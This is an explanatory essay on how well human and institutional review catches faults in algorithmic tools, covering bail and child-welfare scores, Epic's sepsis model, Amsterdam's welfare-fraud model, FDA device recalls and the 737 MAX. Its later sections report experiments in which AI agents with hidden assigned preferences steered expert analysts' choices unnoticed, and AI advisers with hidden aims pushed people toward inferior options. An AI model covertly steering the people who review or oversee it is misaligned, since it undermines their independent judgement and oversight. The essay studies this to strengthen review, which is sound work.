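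In a later study of the same hotline, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions and interviewed the staff. With staff making the decisions, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated was 9 percentage points, compared with the 20 it would have been if the county had followed the tool alone. The staff said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account. The results on accuracy were less clear, so the smaller gap does not establish that the staff made better decisions overall.

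### Judges in Kentucky who went back to old habits

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring a risk assessment in bail decisions, which determine whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants the tool rated as low or moderate risk. Judges could override this default if they gave a reason.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) used data from more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider risk assessments when setting bail. Judges changed how they set bail after the law took effect, but the number of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Both changes then faded as judges returned to their earlier habits.

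The judges relied on the tool less over time, so measuring their behaviour only in the first few months would have overestimated its lasting influence. The endoscopists described earlier may instead have grown more dependent on their AI.

The judges weren't necessarily wrong to depart from the tool. Missed court dates and crimes by people awaiting trial increased along with releases, so a judge who returned to stricter bail might have been reacting to those increases, or might have just found the old way more comfortable. Stevenson's study shows how far the judges moved away from the tool's recommendations, but not which individual departures were good decisions.

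An overall override rate does not show which defendants the overrides help or hurt. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), which also studied Kentucky, found that judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants with a moderate rating than for similar white defendants.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may also accept a score more readily when it confirms what they already believe about a group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence and tested it in three experiments in the Netherlands (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023). Participants made hypothetical decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They also saw information about the teacher that gave them reason to doubt the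 prediction.

In the first experiment, 605 participants followed the algorithm no more often than they followed the human expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, found the same and also varied whether the teacher's name suggested an ethnic minority. Participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group. Whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm made no significant difference.

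Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to choose whom to check and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the general public for other reasons, and the experiment could not separate these explanations.

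Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in any of the three experiments, but they defined it as following an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert. People could follow both far too readily and still show no automation bias under that definition. For pre-deployment review, how often officials accept a wrong score matters more than whether they would accept the same mistake from a colleague.

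Selective adherence also makes averaging over all cases risky. Suppose officials accept 40% of wrong scores overall, but 60% when the wrong score is unfavourable to someone from a minority and 30% otherwise. A gate that checks only the average would miss most of the harm to the minority. Calculating separate rates requires enough wrong scores for each group, which in a small trial may mean creating some deliberately.

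Support from an automated tool can also improve people's predictions. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants, who ranged from online volunteers to professionals who work with the real tool, predicted whether released prisoners would commit a new crime that sent them back to prison. According to the 2022 version of the paper, their predictions were consistently more accurate with the tool's support. People can predict better on average and still accept many of the tool's mistakes, as in the cancer-screening trials. Even so, the improvement is a reason not to treat every official who follows a score as a failed safeguard.

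### Whether human oversight can excuse a flawed tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on a poorly examined assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. Much of the evidence suggests that they can't. Green also argued that the policies themselves cause harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty tool and leave its faults uncorrected by pointing to the official who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

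In both Spanish systems, officials' formal right to disagree with the tool weakens the legal checks on it, however rarely they use that right. A 2015 law requires Spanish public bodies to supervise and audit fully automated decisions. Eticas points out that the law covers only systems with no human involved, so VioGén falls outside it because officers can raise a risk level. In Catalonia, judges treat the prison administration as the decision-maker, which would make it very hard for a prisoner to challenge a RisCanvi rating. The law professor Alejandro Huergo told AlgorithmWatch that the EU's restriction on automated decisions has "a big hole for these cases".

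The Allegheny studies are the best reply to Green. Hotline staff resisted miscalculated scores, while a fully automated system would have acted on every one. Removing their discretion because Polish caseworkers rarely used theirs would be perverse. The intensive-care doctors who rejected unsafe doses are another example. Both groups had their own information about the case and could see that the recommendation didn't fit.

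Green's proposal allows for this. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could then review and approve the plan. Allegheny County could now offer some such evidence. The disagreement is over what to do when an agency has none, and here Green's position seems stronger. An agency that relies on its staff to catch errors is making a factual claim about them, and nothing in the published records from Poland, Spain or Catalonia would support that claim.

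Waiting for proof can also do harm if the tool is better than what it would replace. Before VioGén, police officers judged the danger to a woman from their own experience. The Spanish government says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007, though laws and attitudes also changed in those years. The Star quotes one of the tool's creators as saying that there would be more killings without it. In a pre-deployment review, it could be reasonable to approve a tool that improves on officers working alone, but counting those officers as a safeguard against the tool's errors would still require separate evidence.

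Public bodies can collect that evidence before they commit to a model, as Amsterdam did when it piloted a welfare-fraud model and then dropped it. To find out whether officials catch mistakes, public bodies would need real cases in which someone knows the score is wrong but the official does not, like those Allegheny County got by accident.

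## What reviews of finished models have caught and missed

Allegheny County's staff used miscalculated scores on real families before anyone identified the fault. Much of the published evidence about faulty models comes from audits like the one that found this fault, done after release. An audit has better data than a pre-deployment review because the model has been used on real cases, but it comes too late for the people already misjudged. When an audit finds a serious fault, either an earlier review missed it or there was no earlier review.

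### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 the US company Epic Systems released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals used it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, audited the sepsis model at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They compared its scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or about 7%.

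Epic's sepsis prediction model had an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Picking 18% of patients at random would have missed 82%, so the model did better than chance. But only 183 of the sepsis patients it identified had not received antibiotics in time, so an alert might have helped one patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

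One of the researchers attributed the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to different definitions of sepsis, not an error in Epic's analysis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to a hospital. The Michigan team also excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

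The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Once a doctor has ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis, predicting sepsis is easy but no longer very useful. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in a later test that used only data from before patients with sepsis received treatment or medical tests.

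Of the five failures listed, this looks like poor average accuracy, but a wrongly chosen target and the change of setting also contributed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that published results for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would do well at another.

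Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which used a different statistical method and could be adjusted to each customer's past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. This time the results were consistent with Epic's own tests, which had given 0.83 to 0.86.

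The new version was running live during the study, which may have inflated its measured performance. If an alert prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders could help the patient meet the study's definition of sepsis. This effect was probably small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site. These patients met the criteria within an hour and had no blood count yet, and Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in that period.

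Even the better model needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. At these settings, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, so most alerts were still false.

In August 2025, four years after the audit, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, and 95 were using the new one. Unlike a pre-deployment reviewer, who can stop a release, the Michigan researchers could only publish their findings.

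### A health score that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients with complex illnesses for a programme of extra nursing support and easier access to appointments. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% automatically identified a patient for the programme. A doctor decided whether patients with somewhat lower scores should join.

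The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They also knew what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, which outside auditors of commercial products rarely learn. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent roughly $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore scored sick people as healthier than they were when little had been spent on their care. If equally ill patients had received equal scores, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically would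 have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is the fourth kind of failure, a wrongly chosen target. The researchers exposed the bias by comparing the algorithm's scores with something it was not built to predict.

The doctors were case reviewers who made the final choice for referred patients below the automatic cut-off. They knew their patients and could have chosen those whose scores were too low, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. They could not correct the lowest scores because the algorithm did not refer those patients to them.

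After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. The researchers and the developer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84% without requiring any new kind of data.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's review took place mostly before release. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, a job caseworkers had been doing. The developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits. They left out nationality, gender and age.

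Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project when consulted, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop. It argued that such an intrusive check was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

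Before using the model live, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators examined the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' analysis of the results, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, found that people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as Western nationals. The city's own analysts caught this failure, which was of the second kind, poor accuracy for a subgroup.

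Whether the model looked unfair depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch. The city chose to equalise the first measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. That choice is reasonable, but a gate reviewer should ask which measure will be used before seeing the results, so that the developers can't pick whichever one makes the model look fair.

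The developers retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight and others less, and most of the bias against migrants disappeared. The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before but was barely better at finding faulty applications.

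More than half of the past investigations in the training data had found something worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model's threshold was therefore too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model had wrongly flagged 98 of 800 male applicants and 120 of 800 female applicants, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often, but a fair model would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine.

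The city's account is more favourable. According to its project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement over performance may come from the pilot's design. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so there was no caseworker screening of the same applications to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

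In November 2023, the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The review process worked, but it took a live trial to stop a model that three expert reviews had approved. Caseworkers took over the screening again. In the city's own tests, they had been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same pattern that contributed to the model's cancellation.

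### AI medical devices cleared in the United States

US law requires manufacturers to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling most diagnostic software. Nearly all AI devices use a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not require a trial on patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the count for 2026 in its title.

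Testing on patient outcomes is a high standard, and many devices that don't meet it still have some clinical evidence. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined the 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
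| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

A clinical study could consist of running the software on old scans. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a reported clinical study had published details of the study's design.

Devices without a reported study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one, but the table alone can't show that missing studies led to recalls. Hardware was a bigger factor. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone. When Ren and colleagues took this and other differences into account, they estimated that the risk of recall was 39% higher for devices with no information about a study than for devices with one. The plausible range was from 16% lower to about three and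 a half times as high, so there may be no effect.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link among 950 devices, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. But the study did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which may account for some of the difference.

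Lee and colleagues also found that recalls tend to come early, with 43.4% of 182 recalls in the first 12 months after clearance. The 182 recalls involved only 60 devices, some of them recalled many times, and about 3.4% of all devices had a recall in their first year. In the study by Ren and colleagues, 43 devices had a recall, and half of those recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the study by Lee and colleagues.

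Early recalls suggest that some faults were already present when the FDA cleared the devices, because a fault that appears within months is less likely to come from slow changes in patients or practice. Of the 182 recalls, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, which better clinical testing might have caught. Others involved physical or biochemical hazards, which testing a model's predictions would not reveal.

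Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem reported for the 43 recalled devices, affecting 12 of them, was that people had not used the device as the manufacturer expected. These reports are not detailed enough to show whether anyone deferred to wrong advice, but they fit the fifth kind of failure, in which the person and the system perform poorly together.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of what review missed. In the United States, a recall can be a software correction that leaves the device in use, and it happens only if someone notices a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch too soon. Their products may also have more users, who find more faults. A poor model may never be recalled if few hospitals use it and none test it.

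### The Boeing 737 MAX

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX relied on pilots to correct malfunctions of a new function called MCAS, but nobody had tested their response under realistic conditions. MCAS followed fixed rules and involved no AI. It pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It used only one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when it wasn't too high, then do it again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

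Boeing assessed this hazard and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the assessment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later examined their reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off the electric motor that moved the tail. On this basis, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and requires less demanding safeguards.

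Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) puts the assumed pilot response time at three seconds. ThePrint gives one second to recognise the failure and three more to react.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the sensor failure that would cause it. In a real aircraft, the faulty sensor reading would also shake the control column and trigger warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. An airline crew would therefore face several confusing problems at once instead of the single clear one the test pilots faced.

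In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading. The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, according to ThePrint, and landed safely. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few of these pushes, and all 189 people on board died.

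Nine days later, the FAA told crews more about the symptoms and instructed them to use the existing procedure, so it was still relying on the pilots. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same failure, and all 157 people on board died. The flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the motor appears to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

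The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It did not judge the pilots' actions in that report. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Indonesian investigators named Boeing, the airline and the pilots as contributors to the Lion Air crash. Reviewers still have to assess an aircraft for the crews who will fly it, including the less skilled ones.

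The Lion Air crew fought MCAS for minutes, whereas pilots with automation bias would have deferred to it and let it push the nose down. The crew's wrong-advice acceptance rate was close to zero, but the human check still failed. In the formula for final errors, this failure belongs to the extra term for people who reject a wrong recommendation but then don't reach the right decision. Training pilots to be more sceptical of automation would have been the wrong remedy, because the crew already knew that something was wrong and needed to know what to do about it.

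### Which failures reviewers could have found before release

Each of the five kinds of failure has a documented example among these cases, though some cases involve more than one kind.

| Kind of failure | Example | Review before release | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor average accuracy | Epic's first sepsis model | Missed | Researchers at a hospital using it |
| Poor accuracy for a subgroup | Smart Check, first version | Caught | City analysts, on past applications |
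| Failure in a new setting | Smart Check, retrained version | Missed on past data, caught in the pilot | City analysts, on live applications |
| Wrongly chosen target | The health score based on cost | Missed | Outside researchers |
| Bad joint result of person and system | Boeing 737 MAX | Missed | Accident investigators, after 346 deaths |

Any hospital with access to the scores from Epic's model could have run the Michigan study's test on its own past patients before switching the model on. It would have needed fewer than Michigan's 38,455 hospital stays. With 200 sepsis cases, which Michigan saw in less than a month, the margin of error around an area under the curve of 0.63 is about 0.04 either way, small enough to rule out 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range.

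The bias in the health score was also visible in existing records. The developer already had the diagnoses needed to count chronic conditions, so a reviewer who thought to question the score's target could have found the bias by simply comparing those counts among patients with equal scores.

Boeing could have simulated the failed sensor with all of its alerts, and it had a warning from one of its own test pilots. In a simulator test in 2012, years before certification, the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The FAA and industry had already noted in a joint 2002 study that manufacturers had no satisfactory method for estimating how likely crews were to make errors with a particular design.

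Catching these faults looks easier in hindsight than it was. A reviewer has a limited budget and doesn't know which of a hundred possible tests will expose the fault. Still, the tests that would have worked here were fairly obvious. For example, a reviewer can run a sepsis model on local patients without suspecting a particular fault.

Smart Check's reversed bias is a better example of a failure that past data might not have revealed. The retrained model looked fair on the evidence the city had, and the bias appeared only with new applicants. The excess of investigations was more predictable, because the developers knew that their training data contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than ordinary applications would. It is harder to say whether the FDA could have caught the faults behind the device recalls, because the published recall categories don't describe individual faults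 in enough detail.

### Successes and failures that nobody publishes

Four of the table's five rows contain a miss, but the table can't be used to estimate how often pre-deployment reviews succeed, because successes are less likely to become public. A missed failure can lead to a crash, a lawsuit or a paper in a leading journal. When a hospital tests a model, finds it poor and declines to buy it, or a developer fixes a fault before release, usually nobody outside the organization hears about it.

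Suppose a group of hospitals reviews 100 models, 20 of which have serious faults. The reviewers catch 15 of the 20, and researchers later write papers about two of the five that got through. Anyone who reads only the published work would see two failures and none of the 15 successes.

The missing evidence can also make reviews look better than they are, because faults in unaudited models go uncounted. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code meant to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French benefits agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam handed over its documents at once, while journalists had fought for more than a year to obtain similar material elsewhere. Amsterdam's review is well documented partly because the city was proud of its process, so it is probably not typical.

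Selection also affects the evidence on Epic's sepsis model, because the hospitals that publish studies of it are often large teaching hospitals with very sick patients. TechTarget reports on a review of 22 published studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average area under the curve of 0.65. Those studies covered 34 sites, while the second version of the sepsis model alone runs at 731 hospitals. The first version did worse where sepsis was more common, so the average could be too low for an ordinary hospital. Epic's internal results might help to settle this, but Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting as their source for the company's figures on the second version.

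Public registers could fill some of the gap if they recorded how each review ended. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check marks the model as out of use but does not give the pilot's results. It still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including that the model could judge applications better than a staff member.

Even a complete register would not show which rejections were right, because organisations don't use models that fail review and so nobody sees how they would have performed. Smart Check's team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. That work might have made it fairer than the caseworkers, or might only have moved the bias from one group to another again.

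## How to check that the gate's reviewers judge for themselves

An approval letter shows that a review took place, but not whether the reviewers formed their own view of the model. A review is independent if the reviewers did not build the model, do not gain from its release and can gather their own evidence. An outsider can check most of this from contracts, test files and the dates on them.

### Five checks on independence

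1. Find out who chose the reviewers and who pays them. Ask for the contract or appointment letter, and for the name of the person who can end it. In the triage example, the statistician is in a weak position if the manager who promised the model by March also decides on the statistician's promotion. Signs of failure include a project team that proposed every reviewer, a fee that depends on approval, and a reviewer who objected last time and never got another invitation. A long run of approvals is a weaker sign than it looks. If one model in ten deserves refusal, even perfect reviewers will approve ten in a row about 35% of the time.

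2. Establish whether they can stop the release. Ask who controls the switch that puts the model into use, and ask for a past case in which the reviewers delayed something. The review probably had no such power if the organisation announced the launch date before the review ended, or attached conditions that nobody followed up. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city to stop Smart Check and the city carried on, so the council was giving advice.

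3. List what they could open. Gate reviewers need the frozen model, the raw test cases and the failed runs as well as the successful ones. Ask one of them to reproduce a single figure in the approval file from the raw records. If nobody can, or if every number in the review also appears in the developer's summary, they had access only on paper.

4. Separate their tests from the developer's. Ask for one test that the developer had not already run, and ask who picked the cases. A review that only repeats the developer's tests will also repeat their omissions, as when Boeing's simulator test left out the alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

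5. Check that they reached a view before they read the developer's conclusion. This is a judge-first procedure applied to the gate. The evidence is a dated note, written before anyone opened the developer's summary, that sets out which results would lead the reviewers to refuse the model. If there is no such note, compare the review's wording with the summary's. Shared phrases, or the same strengths in the same order, suggest that the reviewers started from the answer.

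A review can fail one of these checks and still be useful. For example, Amsterdam's analysts worked for the city and still reported the bias in its model. Lack of access is the hardest failure to make up for, because the reviewer can rely only on the developer's word.

Interviews are poor evidence for the last check. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the valuations of the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as strongly as it influenced those of undergraduates. The students admitted this influence, but the agents mostly denied it and attributed their valuations to the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

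### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

Gate reviewers increasingly use AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code, to do the analysis. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much of an expert's judgement remains when an agent does this work. Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested, ran the trial and published it in October 2026 with a summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*.

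KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked 50 analysts to evaluate an invented farming cooperative's advisory service and recommend whether to extend or end it. All the analysts specialised in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme has changed. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before it would pay for more.

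To get an estimate, each analyst had to make four choices in which either option was defensible:

- measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
- compare farms' changes over time, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments;
- estimate the effect for the enrolled farms or for the whole membership;
- count every farm equally or give more weight to the larger producers.

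For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction directed the agent to argue for that option honestly, leave the data alone and switch if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts knew nothing about this.

On the four analytical choices, analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time. This overstates the agent's effect, because a coin flip decided which side the agent favoured, and analysts would have matched it half the time by chance. The difference between the two arms is a better measure. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Roughly, the agent's recommendation determined 72% of the choices, and in the other 28% the analyst would have chosen the same option either way.

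The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 points), which was not statistically significant. But the agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the sides it took on those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The earlier choices probably mattered because they could push the estimated gain across the board's threshold. Each could move the gain by several percentage points, and the threshold was only 3% to 4%, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press report on the trial.

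Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick also reports that nobody suspected the agent had been assigned a side, and that analysts who followed it every time were as confident as the rest.

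It is easy to read too much into the 15% figure. Analysts who have to justify a statistical method will normally give the reasons for it and may not think to say where those reasons came from, even if they heard a good argument and accepted it. As Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge, the trial can't distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along. In either case, the written justification doesn't show an auditor how much of the judgement came from the agent.

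The agent swayed analysts without deceiving them, by arguing for one option and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might prefer the other. In 77% of the decisions it gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even when analysts had already taken a side, 60% switched if the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than if it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, though a trial of 50 people would detect only large differences.

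### How far the result carries

The trial had one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the plan offers less protection than usual against choosing an analysis to fit the data. Such a choice could not explain an effect as large as 72 points, but exploratory findings such as the 82% are less secure.

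The researchers also assigned the agent a side, which ordinary agents don't have. But ordinary agents also favor some options over others. KIberblick reports that when the researchers assigned the agent no side, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs.

More importantly, both options were defensible every time, so following the agent was never an error. The 86% is therefore not the rate at which analysts accepted wrong advice, and it does not belong in the formula for final errors. The trial measured who decided, but did not test whether the analysts would have caught a plain mistake.

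The analysts may well have made fewer mistakes with the agent than without it. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. But according to 新智元, the comparison group was 11 analysts who had chosen to work without AI, so the 55% would be about six people. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, but nobody assigned those analysts at random, and people who decline an AI agent may differ from those who accept one. This is also the result that most flatters the company that ran the trial, whereas the main finding is awkward for it to publish.

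Given the two findings, banning agents looks like a bad way to protect a gate's independence. Under a ban, the hospital's statistician might make every judgement personally and still get the code wrong. It is better for the statistician to write down the analytical choices before opening the agent, and then let the agent write the code.

Suppose the agent is analysing the triage model's silent run. Somebody has to decide whether to identify sepsis from billing codes or charts, whether to include children, whether to count alerts or patients, and how many hours' warning makes an alert useful. With two options for each, there are 16 analyses, and an agent can run them all in the time an analyst once needed for one. If the model passes in 15 of the 16, the choices hardly matter. If it passes in only nine, the committee has to justify its choices in writing, and it should be suspicious if the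 developer's own analysis is one of the nine.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) suggests giving the agent standing instructions to make its choices explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick reports similar advice from the researchers, who also propose that agents ask for the user's view first. These ideas are sensible, but the trial tested none of them.

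Reviewers can't rely on noticing that an agent is steering them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday financial or emotional decisions. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option raised the odds that people would prefer it by five to eight times, yet in the financial scenarios 87% and 79% of participants called the two kinds of misleading adviser helpful. The participants were members of the public choosing things like fitness trackers, so the numbers don't transfer to a review committee, but they suggest that "the team found the agent helpful" is very weak evidence in an approval file.

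If the developer and the gate reviewers use the same agent, its default choices can enter the evidence twice. The developer's analysis and the review will then agree, which will look like confirmation. IT之家 reports that the researchers gave this warning about AI safety reviews in particular. The same problem arises when two nurses both see the same recommendation. Using a different model, or having a person set the choices first, would reduce it.

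But human reviewers also have their own biases. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many research teams used the same data to test whether immigration weakens support for social policy. A reanalysis had found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their answers differed. When two coding agents' instructions included an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. So beliefs can influence an agent's calculations less than those of a partisan researcher. This is consistent with Anthropic's trial, where the danger was the effect of the agent's arguments on the person.

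### When the reviewer is a machine reading another machine's report

Some gates now have a language model read the output of other software and draw conclusions from it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how critically language models read such output. They asked models to look for security flaws in short pieces of C and C++ code, with notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true, while others falsely said that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing. The study covered 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

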